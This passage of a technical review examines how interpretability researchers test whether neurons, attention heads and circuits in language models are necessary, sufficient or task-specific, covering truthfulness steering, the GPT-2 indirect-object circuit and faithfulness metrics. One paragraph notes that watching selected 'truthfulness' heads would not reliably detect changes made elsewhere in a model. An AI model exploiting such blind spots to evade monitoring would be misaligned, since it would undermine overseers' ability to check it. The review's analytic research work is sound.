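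The selections also failed a test of specificity. On all three benchmarks about other people's beliefs, ablating units selected for mathematics did more damage than ablating units selected for reasoning about beliefs. A better localizer might succeed, because this one used only ten stories per condition, and Jamaa and colleagues suggest using a broader sample. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) points to the same weakness in rankings of single neurons, since ablating neurons from the bottom of a ranking upwards sometimes worked better than starting from the top.

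Ablation can have domain-specific effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons by attribution instead of contrast and found that accuracy in every domain fell more when that domain's own neurons were ablated than when another domain's were. This test is stricter than a comparison with random neurons, because neurons that matter to everything would fail it.

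### A large effect on the wrong tasks

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) found that zeroing 28 contrastively selected neurons in Qwen3-1.7B lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by 17.8 points. These were the neurons whose output size differed most between 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing plausible continuations of short texts, and 10,000 random inputs.

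| Benchmark | Intact accuracy (%) | 28 random neurons removed | 28 high-difference neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 66.9 | 66.9 | 52.9 |
| XStoryCloze (ending a story) | 72.4 | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| XWinograd (resolving pronouns) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 45.9 | 46.1 | 32.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 36.3 | 36.2 | 2.0 |

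Removing the neurons with the largest average output instead lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the contrast was much better than size alone at identifying neurons the model needs. The paper presents this as evidence that the high-difference neurons are sensitive to the task. But removing them lowered the score far more on TriviaQA than on HellaSwag, the benchmark used to choose them. These neurons are necessary for many kinds of question, and the results don't link them to continuing a text in particular. Comparing HellaSwag with another benchmark in a similar format would have been a better way to look for neurons specific to HellaSwag.

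### Little effect from highly selective units

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found the opposite pattern in BERT, an older language model that turns a text into internal vectors. They trained a probe on 9,216 of BERT's activations to tell human writing from the output of a particular AI model, with a penalty that forced the probe to use few activations. The trained probe used 53 to 92 of them, depending on the AI model and the training data. To test these "neurons", they used a second probe that takes all 9,216 activations as input.

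Replacing the selected activations with their averages barely changed the second probe's accuracy. For five of the six AI models, it fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.00 to 0.02 for random activations. For Cohere's model, it fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06. But copying the selected activations from an AI text into a human one changed the probe's classification 10 to 16 times as often as copying random activations did, though still in only 1 to 8% of cases.

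Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so each activation contributes separately, as in Khemais's simplified network. Copying an activation from an AI text into a human text moves it, on average, from the human mean to the AI mean, while mean ablation moves it only halfway, because the data contained equal numbers of both kinds of text. In either case, the thousands of other activations still push the probe's sum toward the right answer.

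The experiment also provides little evidence about BERT itself. Blicharz and Grunwald changed recorded activations and passed them straight to the probe, so the changes never went through BERT's later layers. BERT was not trained to detect AI text, and the result concerns which of its activations the probe can use.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied a behaviour that GPT-2 small does perform, completing the sentences with two names. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a set of 1,024. For each of 16 names, he compared the features' activations when the name was the correct answer with their activations when it was the repeated, wrong one. Every name had at least one feature whose activation averaged 30 to 52 when the name was correct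 and 0 to 7 when it was wrong.

Removing one such feature lowered the margin, which was about 3.7, by an average of 0.67 when the feature's name was the correct answer, and hardly changed it for other names. This is good evidence that the features are content-specific. But removing 15 of them together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the model has redundant pathways.

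The number 15 makes the joint removal look like a stronger test of redundancy than it is. The ten most selective features each respond to a different name, and each prompt has only one correct name, so most of the removed features would have been nearly inactive on any given prompt. Removing many features that respond to the same name would be a better test.

Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Across ten features the correlation was −0.56. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least that strong would still arise by chance almost one time in ten. The ratio is also a poor measure of strength, because it becomes very large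 whenever a feature is almost inactive in the second condition.

### How many random sets to compare with

Whether a selection looks successful can depend on the comparison group. Wilam tested the neurons for 16 Python constructs at places where the grammar determines the next token, such as the colon after `try`. For each construct, he zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly, 7,373 in all, and measured how much worse the model predicted the required token.

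At the end of training, the selected neurons did more damage than the average random set of the same size for 14 of the 16 constructs. The median excess was 0.40 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell by a further factor of about 1.5. For `try` the excess was 5.95 nats, a factor of about 380.

Wilam then compared each selection with 320 random sets. Only 8 of the 16 selections did more damage than every random set. A few random sets did very large damage, apparently because they included neurons the model depends on generally. An experimenter who draws only a handful of random sets may miss these cases and overestimate how unusual the selected neurons are. Even the results for those eight selections show only that the neurons matter more than random ones for their construct. Many neurons were selected for several constructs, so removing them might do similar damage elsewhere.

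### The truthfulness heads

Another way to check a selection is to edit the chosen components and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines this kind of evidence using *inference-time intervention*, an earlier method for making a model's answers more truthful. The paper uses Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

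The method first runs the model on questions paired with true and false answers and records each head's output at the last token. It trains a probe on each head to distinguish the true answers from the false ones, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads it then computes a steering vector, which points from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. While the model writes an answer, the method adds this vector to the head's output at every token:

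new stream = x + W(o + αθ)

Here x is the residual stream before the attention block, o is the list of all the heads' outputs in that layer, and W is the matrix that maps them into the stream. The vector θ contains the steering vectors for the selected heads and zeros for the others, and α sets the steering strength. As in the paper, the formula leaves out the MLP block and rescaling.

Judge models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and Wang and Veitch multiplied the two scores so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. They repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. At this stage, the contrastive selection, the successful intervention and the matched random control all pointed to the same 16 heads.

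Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair. The probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe is likely to get a noisy steering vector. Steering that head may then fail because of the vector rather than the location. They argue that a fair comparison has to use the best possible edit at each location.

To find one, they turned the questions into pairs of a true and a false answer and trained the edit to favour the true one. The training minimizes the average of

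(log[P(true) / P₀(true)] − log[P(false) / P₀(false)] − 1/(2τ))²

where P is an answer's probability under the edited model and P₀ its probability under the original. The last term sets a target for how far the edit should shift the balance. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the odds of the true answer relative to the false one should grow by a factor of about 2.7. The fixed target discourages the edit from pushing the probabilities further than that.

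The edit itself has almost the same form as the steering method:

new stream = x + W(o + (a · o)b)

The vector b replaces θ and is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The product a · o replaces the fixed strength α, so the size of the edit can vary from token to token. Because the formula is equivalent to a small change in W, Wang and Veitch could train a and b with standard fine-tuning methods.

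Optimized edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as optimized edits to all 1,024 heads. But optimized edits at the random heads often worked just as well, even at those where the standard steering vectors had failed. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, roughly 210 of the model's heads would work, although with only 24 heads tested, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

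The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of judging what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though not for controlling its output. They caution that this advantage is not rigorous evidence of location either.

### Whether an optimized edit tests location

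Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits cannot by themselves show where a behaviour is located. Their experiment supports this well, since editing heads with no apparent connection to truthfulness produced the same kind of success. They also make the stronger claim that localization "clearly fails" in their example.

One could reply that an optimized edit tests whether a location can control the behaviour, which has little to do with where the unmodified model produces it. The training used 6,560 pairs of true and false answers, so it could have added a new tendency to the model instead of strengthening an existing one. Changing the constant in the four-unit network likewise produces "Paris", though the constant never carried the fact. Editing a random head could similarly control the behaviour even if that head plays no part in producing it in the unmodified model.

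The form of the edit makes this reply more plausible. Wang and Veitch restrict b to the chosen heads, but the vector a can read the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a single head can therefore detect a useful signal in the other 31 and use the chosen head only to write into the residual stream, so the chosen head need not contain any information about truthfulness. Makelov and colleagues found something similar when their search produced an effective direction in a block with random weights. With enough optimization, an edit can work through a place that normally plays no part in the behaviour.

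The reply leaves open the possibility that the 16 heads are special, but gives no evidence that they are. Anyone who accepts it must also give up the original argument from the steering vectors, because that argument relied on successful control too. The reply doesn't help with monitoring either. Wang and Veitch point out that if changes at unrelated heads can alter how truthful a model is, watching the 16 selected heads won't reliably detect such a change.

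A more direct test would involve no training. An experimenter could replace the outputs of the 16 heads with their values from other questions, measure whether the unmodified model becomes less truthful, and repeat this with many random sets of heads. If truthfulness fell only when the selected heads' outputs were replaced, that would be evidence that the model normally relies on those heads. Wang and Veitch's edits only add to the heads' outputs, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

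## Circuits: whether a set of components is sufficient on its own

A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They usually test it by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Restoring an answer and producing one

This test is harder to pass than causal tracing, although both are called tests of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize".

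Suppose the corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Copying the neuron's clean activation into the corrupted run brings back "Prize", so the neuron is enough to *restore* the answer. If an experimenter instead runs the clean prompt and ablates everything except the neuron, the neuron must compute its own activation. Without the head, it no longer receives "Nobel", and the model loses the answer. The set must contain both the head and the neuron to *produce* the answer.

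### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which sought to explain how GPT-2 small handles the task with two names, called indirect object identification. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to". On 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name (here "Mary") 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

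The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Pass this to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
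| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, which changes only what one component sends directly to a chosen target. They first targeted the final scores and found the name movers and negative name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the step to find the heads that feed those.

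To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages preserve the grammar and the general signal that a name should come next, but not the information that one name is repeated. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved that information too, because each of those sentences repeats a name.

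The test of the 26 heads left all the MLP blocks running. The model cannot do the task when every MLP block after the first layer is ablated, so the heads are not sufficient on their own. The claim is that they are the only heads the model needs, given intact MLP blocks and a signal to produce a name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Let F(C) be the average margin when only circuit C is kept, and F(M) the average margin of the full model.

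*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap between the full model's margin and the circuit's was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin. A simpler circuit, without any negative or backup name movers, had a gap of only 0.1. By this measure alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation, even though it omits heads that affect the answer.

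*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same components. For every subset K of the circuit, this score should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the four-unit network, the margin is m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5. If ablation means setting a unit to zero, the circuit of h1 and h3 has the same margin as the whole network, 0.5. Removing h1 from both lowers the circuit's margin to −0.5, but the network's stays at 0.5 because it still has h2. The difference gives an incompleteness score of 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a unit even though its margin matched the network's.

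A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The scores were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But Wang and colleagues also searched for the worst subsets and found scores as high as 3.09, nearly the model's entire margin. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

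*Minimality* requires every component v to matter, at least after some other set K has been removed:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing K first lets backup heads count, since h2 matters only once h1 is gone. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of the model's margin. The test is lenient because the experimenter may choose a different K for each head.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct name should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John", the wrong name, instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have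 thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Six choices behind one score

The 87% figure depends on how the test was done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or features |
| Component type | Nodes (everything a component sends out), edges (what it sends to one later component), or whole paths from input to output |
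| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | Change the circuit, or change everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two made the same six choices. The last two choices determine which kind of sufficiency a study tests. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run lets clean information travel through connections outside the circuit, while damaging everything else in a clean run blocks those connections.

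Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Averaging over more reference sentences raised it. The score was also higher when the correct name came second in the prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports a circuit that scored −0.12 on the name order used to find it and 0.20 on the opposite order.

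The largest concern was the change from ablating nodes to ablating edges. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues came closest to testing the original hypothesis when they ablated the omitted connections at those positions, and the median score was then well over 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that testing by nodes can make a circuit look better than it is, since its components can use connections that nobody identified as part of it.

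In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) quantified the effect of the replacement value. They tested the original circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods: ACDC, which removes connections one at a time when doing so barely changes the output; EAP-IG, the gradient method; and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to remove. They also tested a circuit for completing docstrings, the text that documents a Python function. A score of 1 is a perfect match on average.

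| Circuit | Average | Value from another prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Two names, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Two names, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Two names, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstrings, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

The choice of replacement values changes the circuits' ranking as well as their scores. On the task with two names, Edge Pruning's circuit has the score furthest from 1 with averages and the score closest to 1 with values from another prompt.

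The choice of ablation also affects results for factual recall. Miller and colleagues examined a proposed circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with average activations, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used another athlete's activations, it was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport. The second test therefore measures whether the circuit can overcome a wrong answer supplied by the ablation, as well as whether it can produce the right one. The circuit's accuracy also differed greatly between the two ablations.

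To test whether the kind of ablation changes which components belong in the circuit, they used Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer. One program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but ablation with values from another prompt leaves the information unchanged, so under that method the connection can be left out. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this task, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined by the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

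Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a correct circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation. The disagreement between zero ablation and resampling is informative because only zero ablation counts constant signals, such as h3 in the toy network. Differences caused by the number of reference sentences have no such interpretation and only make a score less reliable.

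### Above 100%, and failures hidden by averages

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. For example, if the included components add 4 to the margin and the omitted ones subtract 1, the model's margin is 3 and the circuit's is 4, a score of 133%. Leaving out those components makes the circuit better at the task than the model, but also makes it a less accurate description of the model.

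Scores above and below 100% can also cancel out in the average. If the model has a margin of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has margins of 8 and 0, the average score is 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the indirect-object circuit varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

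The score also depends on whether we average the margins before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 98%, while dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

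Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit was a compromise between prompts, but the scores still varied greatly. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model barely favoured either answer, so the calculation divided by a number near zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the scores in the tens of thousands of percent well, but less obviously explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

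### Comparing circuits with chance

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how well other circuits would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. They allowed a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
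- *Independence*: after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
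| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text describes the circuit as minimal, but fewer than half of its edges were significant according to the appendix. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers, and the other two trained circuits come from GPT-2 small.

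The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much, so a circuit whose margin was always 0.01 below the model's would fail. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the model on 24% of prompts. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant departure from the ideal, so passing is easier with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real departure.

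The minimality result need not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit mattered, because the two tests treat backups differently. In the toy network, a complete circuit contains h1, h2 and h3, but removing one unit at a time makes h1 look unnecessary. It matters under Wang and colleagues' earlier criterion, which lets the experimenter remove h2 first. A network with full redundancy therefore cannot have a circuit that is both complete by the earlier definition and minimal by the later one. In practice, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

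Two more flexible tests compare each circuit with random ones. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. The *partial necessity* test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

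In the removal test, ablating the entire model with replacement values from matched prompts did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation, so a large effect from removing a circuit can depend partly on the replacement values. Even so, these tests show that the published circuits are far better than random selections, although none of the circuits from trained models meets the full ideal.

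### Repairing the metrics

Some later work changes how researchers calculate faithfulness. *MIB* fixes the matched prompts for each task and measures the circuit against a model with every component ablated:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the margin and ∅ is the empty circuit. The benchmark uses two metrics to separate goals that were previously conflated in a single score. CPR is the area under f across circuit sizes, so an f of 1.3 raises it more than an f of 1. CMD is the area between f and 1, so an f of 1.3 counts as an error of 0.3. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CPR for finding components that help the model succeed and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

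CMD prevents scores above and below 1 from cancelling across circuit sizes, but *MIB* still averages over prompts before comparing. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, adapt the idea to single prompts:

score = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M on the corrupted prompt)|, 1)

The new metric always lies between 0 and 1 and treats overshooting and undershooting alike. It prevents one extreme prompt from dominating an average, but small denominators are still a problem. They give two examples, measured as differences in probability. In the first, the model scored −0.04 and the circuit 0.10. In the second, the model scored 0.96 and the circuit −0.13. The old metric gave 2.15 and −1.57. The new one gives 0 for both, although the gap between model and circuit is almost eight times as large in the second example.

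Other proposals address the choice of replacement value. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits that provably stay faithful over a continuous range of replacement values, instead of only the sampled ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits on six separate aspects because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

None of this makes faithfulness a test of necessity. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore add a score they call *kill*:

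kill(C) = [m(M) − m(M without C)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

The kill score equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidate components. With Colosseum values as replacements, the toy circuit of h1 and h3 has a faithfulness of 1 but a kill score of 0, because h2 preserves the answer when h1 and h3 are removed. A low kill score therefore does not prove that the model does not use the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give small circuits more weight than *MIB* does, because almost any ranking recovers the behaviour once the circuit contains half the model.

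A circuit can also differ from the model by answering correctly where the model makes errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model more than 99% of the time and reproduce none of its errors. With averages as replacements, the indirect-object circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. The difference remained when they compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins, so close calls don't fully explain it.

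They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. Adding 63 pairs of heads and token positions more than tripled the size of the circuit. On new prompts, the additions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Comparable random additions reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

Some of the missing computation involved the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit went back to choosing the correct name for 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object sometimes determines which name the model chooses, even though the three-step procedure of finding, discarding and copying names does not use it.

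## Circuits: whether the set is unique and specific to its task

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still be one of many that would do so, or consist of components that the model needs for every task. Researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, assuming that there is only one and that it is specific to that behaviour.

### Networks small enough to search completely

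In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A full explanation of this network consists of an algorithm built from logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) and a list of the neurons that carry out each gate.

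Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start from an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They test the match by patching, or swapping activations between runs. If the match is right, each swap should change the network's output exactly as the corresponding swap changes the algorithm's output. Both approaches can give more than one answer at each of their two stages, as they did in the XOR network.

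| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour? | 85 circuits do so without error |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | 536 on average |
| Does only one algorithm match the network? | Both of the algorithms tested match perfectly |
| Does an algorithm match in only one place? | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms together |

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. In the four-unit network, where m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5, six sets of units keep the right answer when everything else is set to zero. Three of these are the other three with h4 added, and h4 does nothing. Some of the competing algorithms are also nearly the same. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 candidate formulas and found that four matched. One is "A or B, and not both" and another is "not (both or neither)". These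 two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false.

Some of the alternatives are not duplicates, however. The pair h1 and h3 differs from the pair h2 and h3, and neither contains anything superfluous. Likewise, in the second XOR network, either of two neurons could serve as "A or B". Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The implications for language models are unclear, because they learn far more tasks but also have far more components.

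### Different circuits that do the same job

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a sequence of random words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again. The model has to supply the word that came next the first time.

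The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of the bands. The task and the search method, ACDC, stayed the same. Three searches for each of the five sets of words gave 75 circuits.

The study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average index of 0.366, only slightly lower than the 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Most of the variation came from running the search again on new prompts, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

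The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. On a new sample from the same band, a circuit kept an average of 99% to 102% of its accuracy, depending on the model. To look for specialization, the study took the connections common to all five sets of words and added those unique to one band. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

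A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pairing. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

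### Circuits that depend on the analyst's settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, mainly changed the analysis, whereas the Pythia study kept it fixed and changed the prompts. Mahale asked whether two competent auditors would give a regulator the same account of a model, using GPT-2 small and the task with two names.

Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the evaluation metric and the rule for setting the circuit's size. Every setting came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short standard statement of its size class and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

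The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. About 48% of circuits pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. The choice of evaluation metric mattered most, but 59% of pairs still disagreed when it was held constant. The median Jaccard index between pairs was only 0.04.

Circuit size explains much of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the index between the smallest and the largest cannot exceed 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only their layers, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The remaining disagreement came entirely from circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer. This is still a serious problem for an audit, because small circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand.

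Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their differences, by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts. Since two circuits will sometimes agree by luck, Mahale corrected for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not one mechanism described in different ways.

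This result is compatible with the Pythia study, despite appearing to contradict it, because many of Mahale's circuits could hardly do the task. A third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and at the smallest size accuracy was about 51%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits that perform at chance have no common function to find. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

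Mahale's largest circuits answered correctly about 95% of the time, yet kappa was near zero. At that accuracy, kappa depends almost entirely on the few errors, so two circuits could reach their correct answers in the same way and still have a low kappa because they fail on different borderline prompts.

The Pythia circuits may do the same. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, which is about what chance would produce given their average accuracy of 88 to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of prompts if both were 88% accurate (0.88² + 0.12²), and on 92% if both were 96% accurate. The agreement therefore adds little to the case for a common mechanism.

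The better evidence from Pythia is the transfer between bands, together with a patching experiment on the full models. The study copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. At the best layer, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, as it did within a band. Mahale ran no comparable test, and the Pythia study does not show the effect of changing all seven settings. Mahale planned to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M but had not done so by August 2026, so the evidence on settings comes from one model and one task.

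### Components that recur across prompts and across tasks

Even a circuit that every search finds may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with two names, a multiple-choice question about colours in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

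For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component with a gradient method and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit is the set of components that appear in at least half of these lists. They did this for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and separately for individual MLP neurons, each time with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. They summarized the results with three measures.

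*Reuse* is how much of a typical prompt's list the task circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of (components in both the prompt's list and the task circuit) / (components in the prompt's list)

*Necessity* compares zeroing the circuit with zeroing a matched random control from outside it:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

The *specificity gap* for task A compares its own circuit with those of the other tasks:

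gap = drop in A's accuracy without A's circuit − average drop in A's accuracy without each other task's circuit

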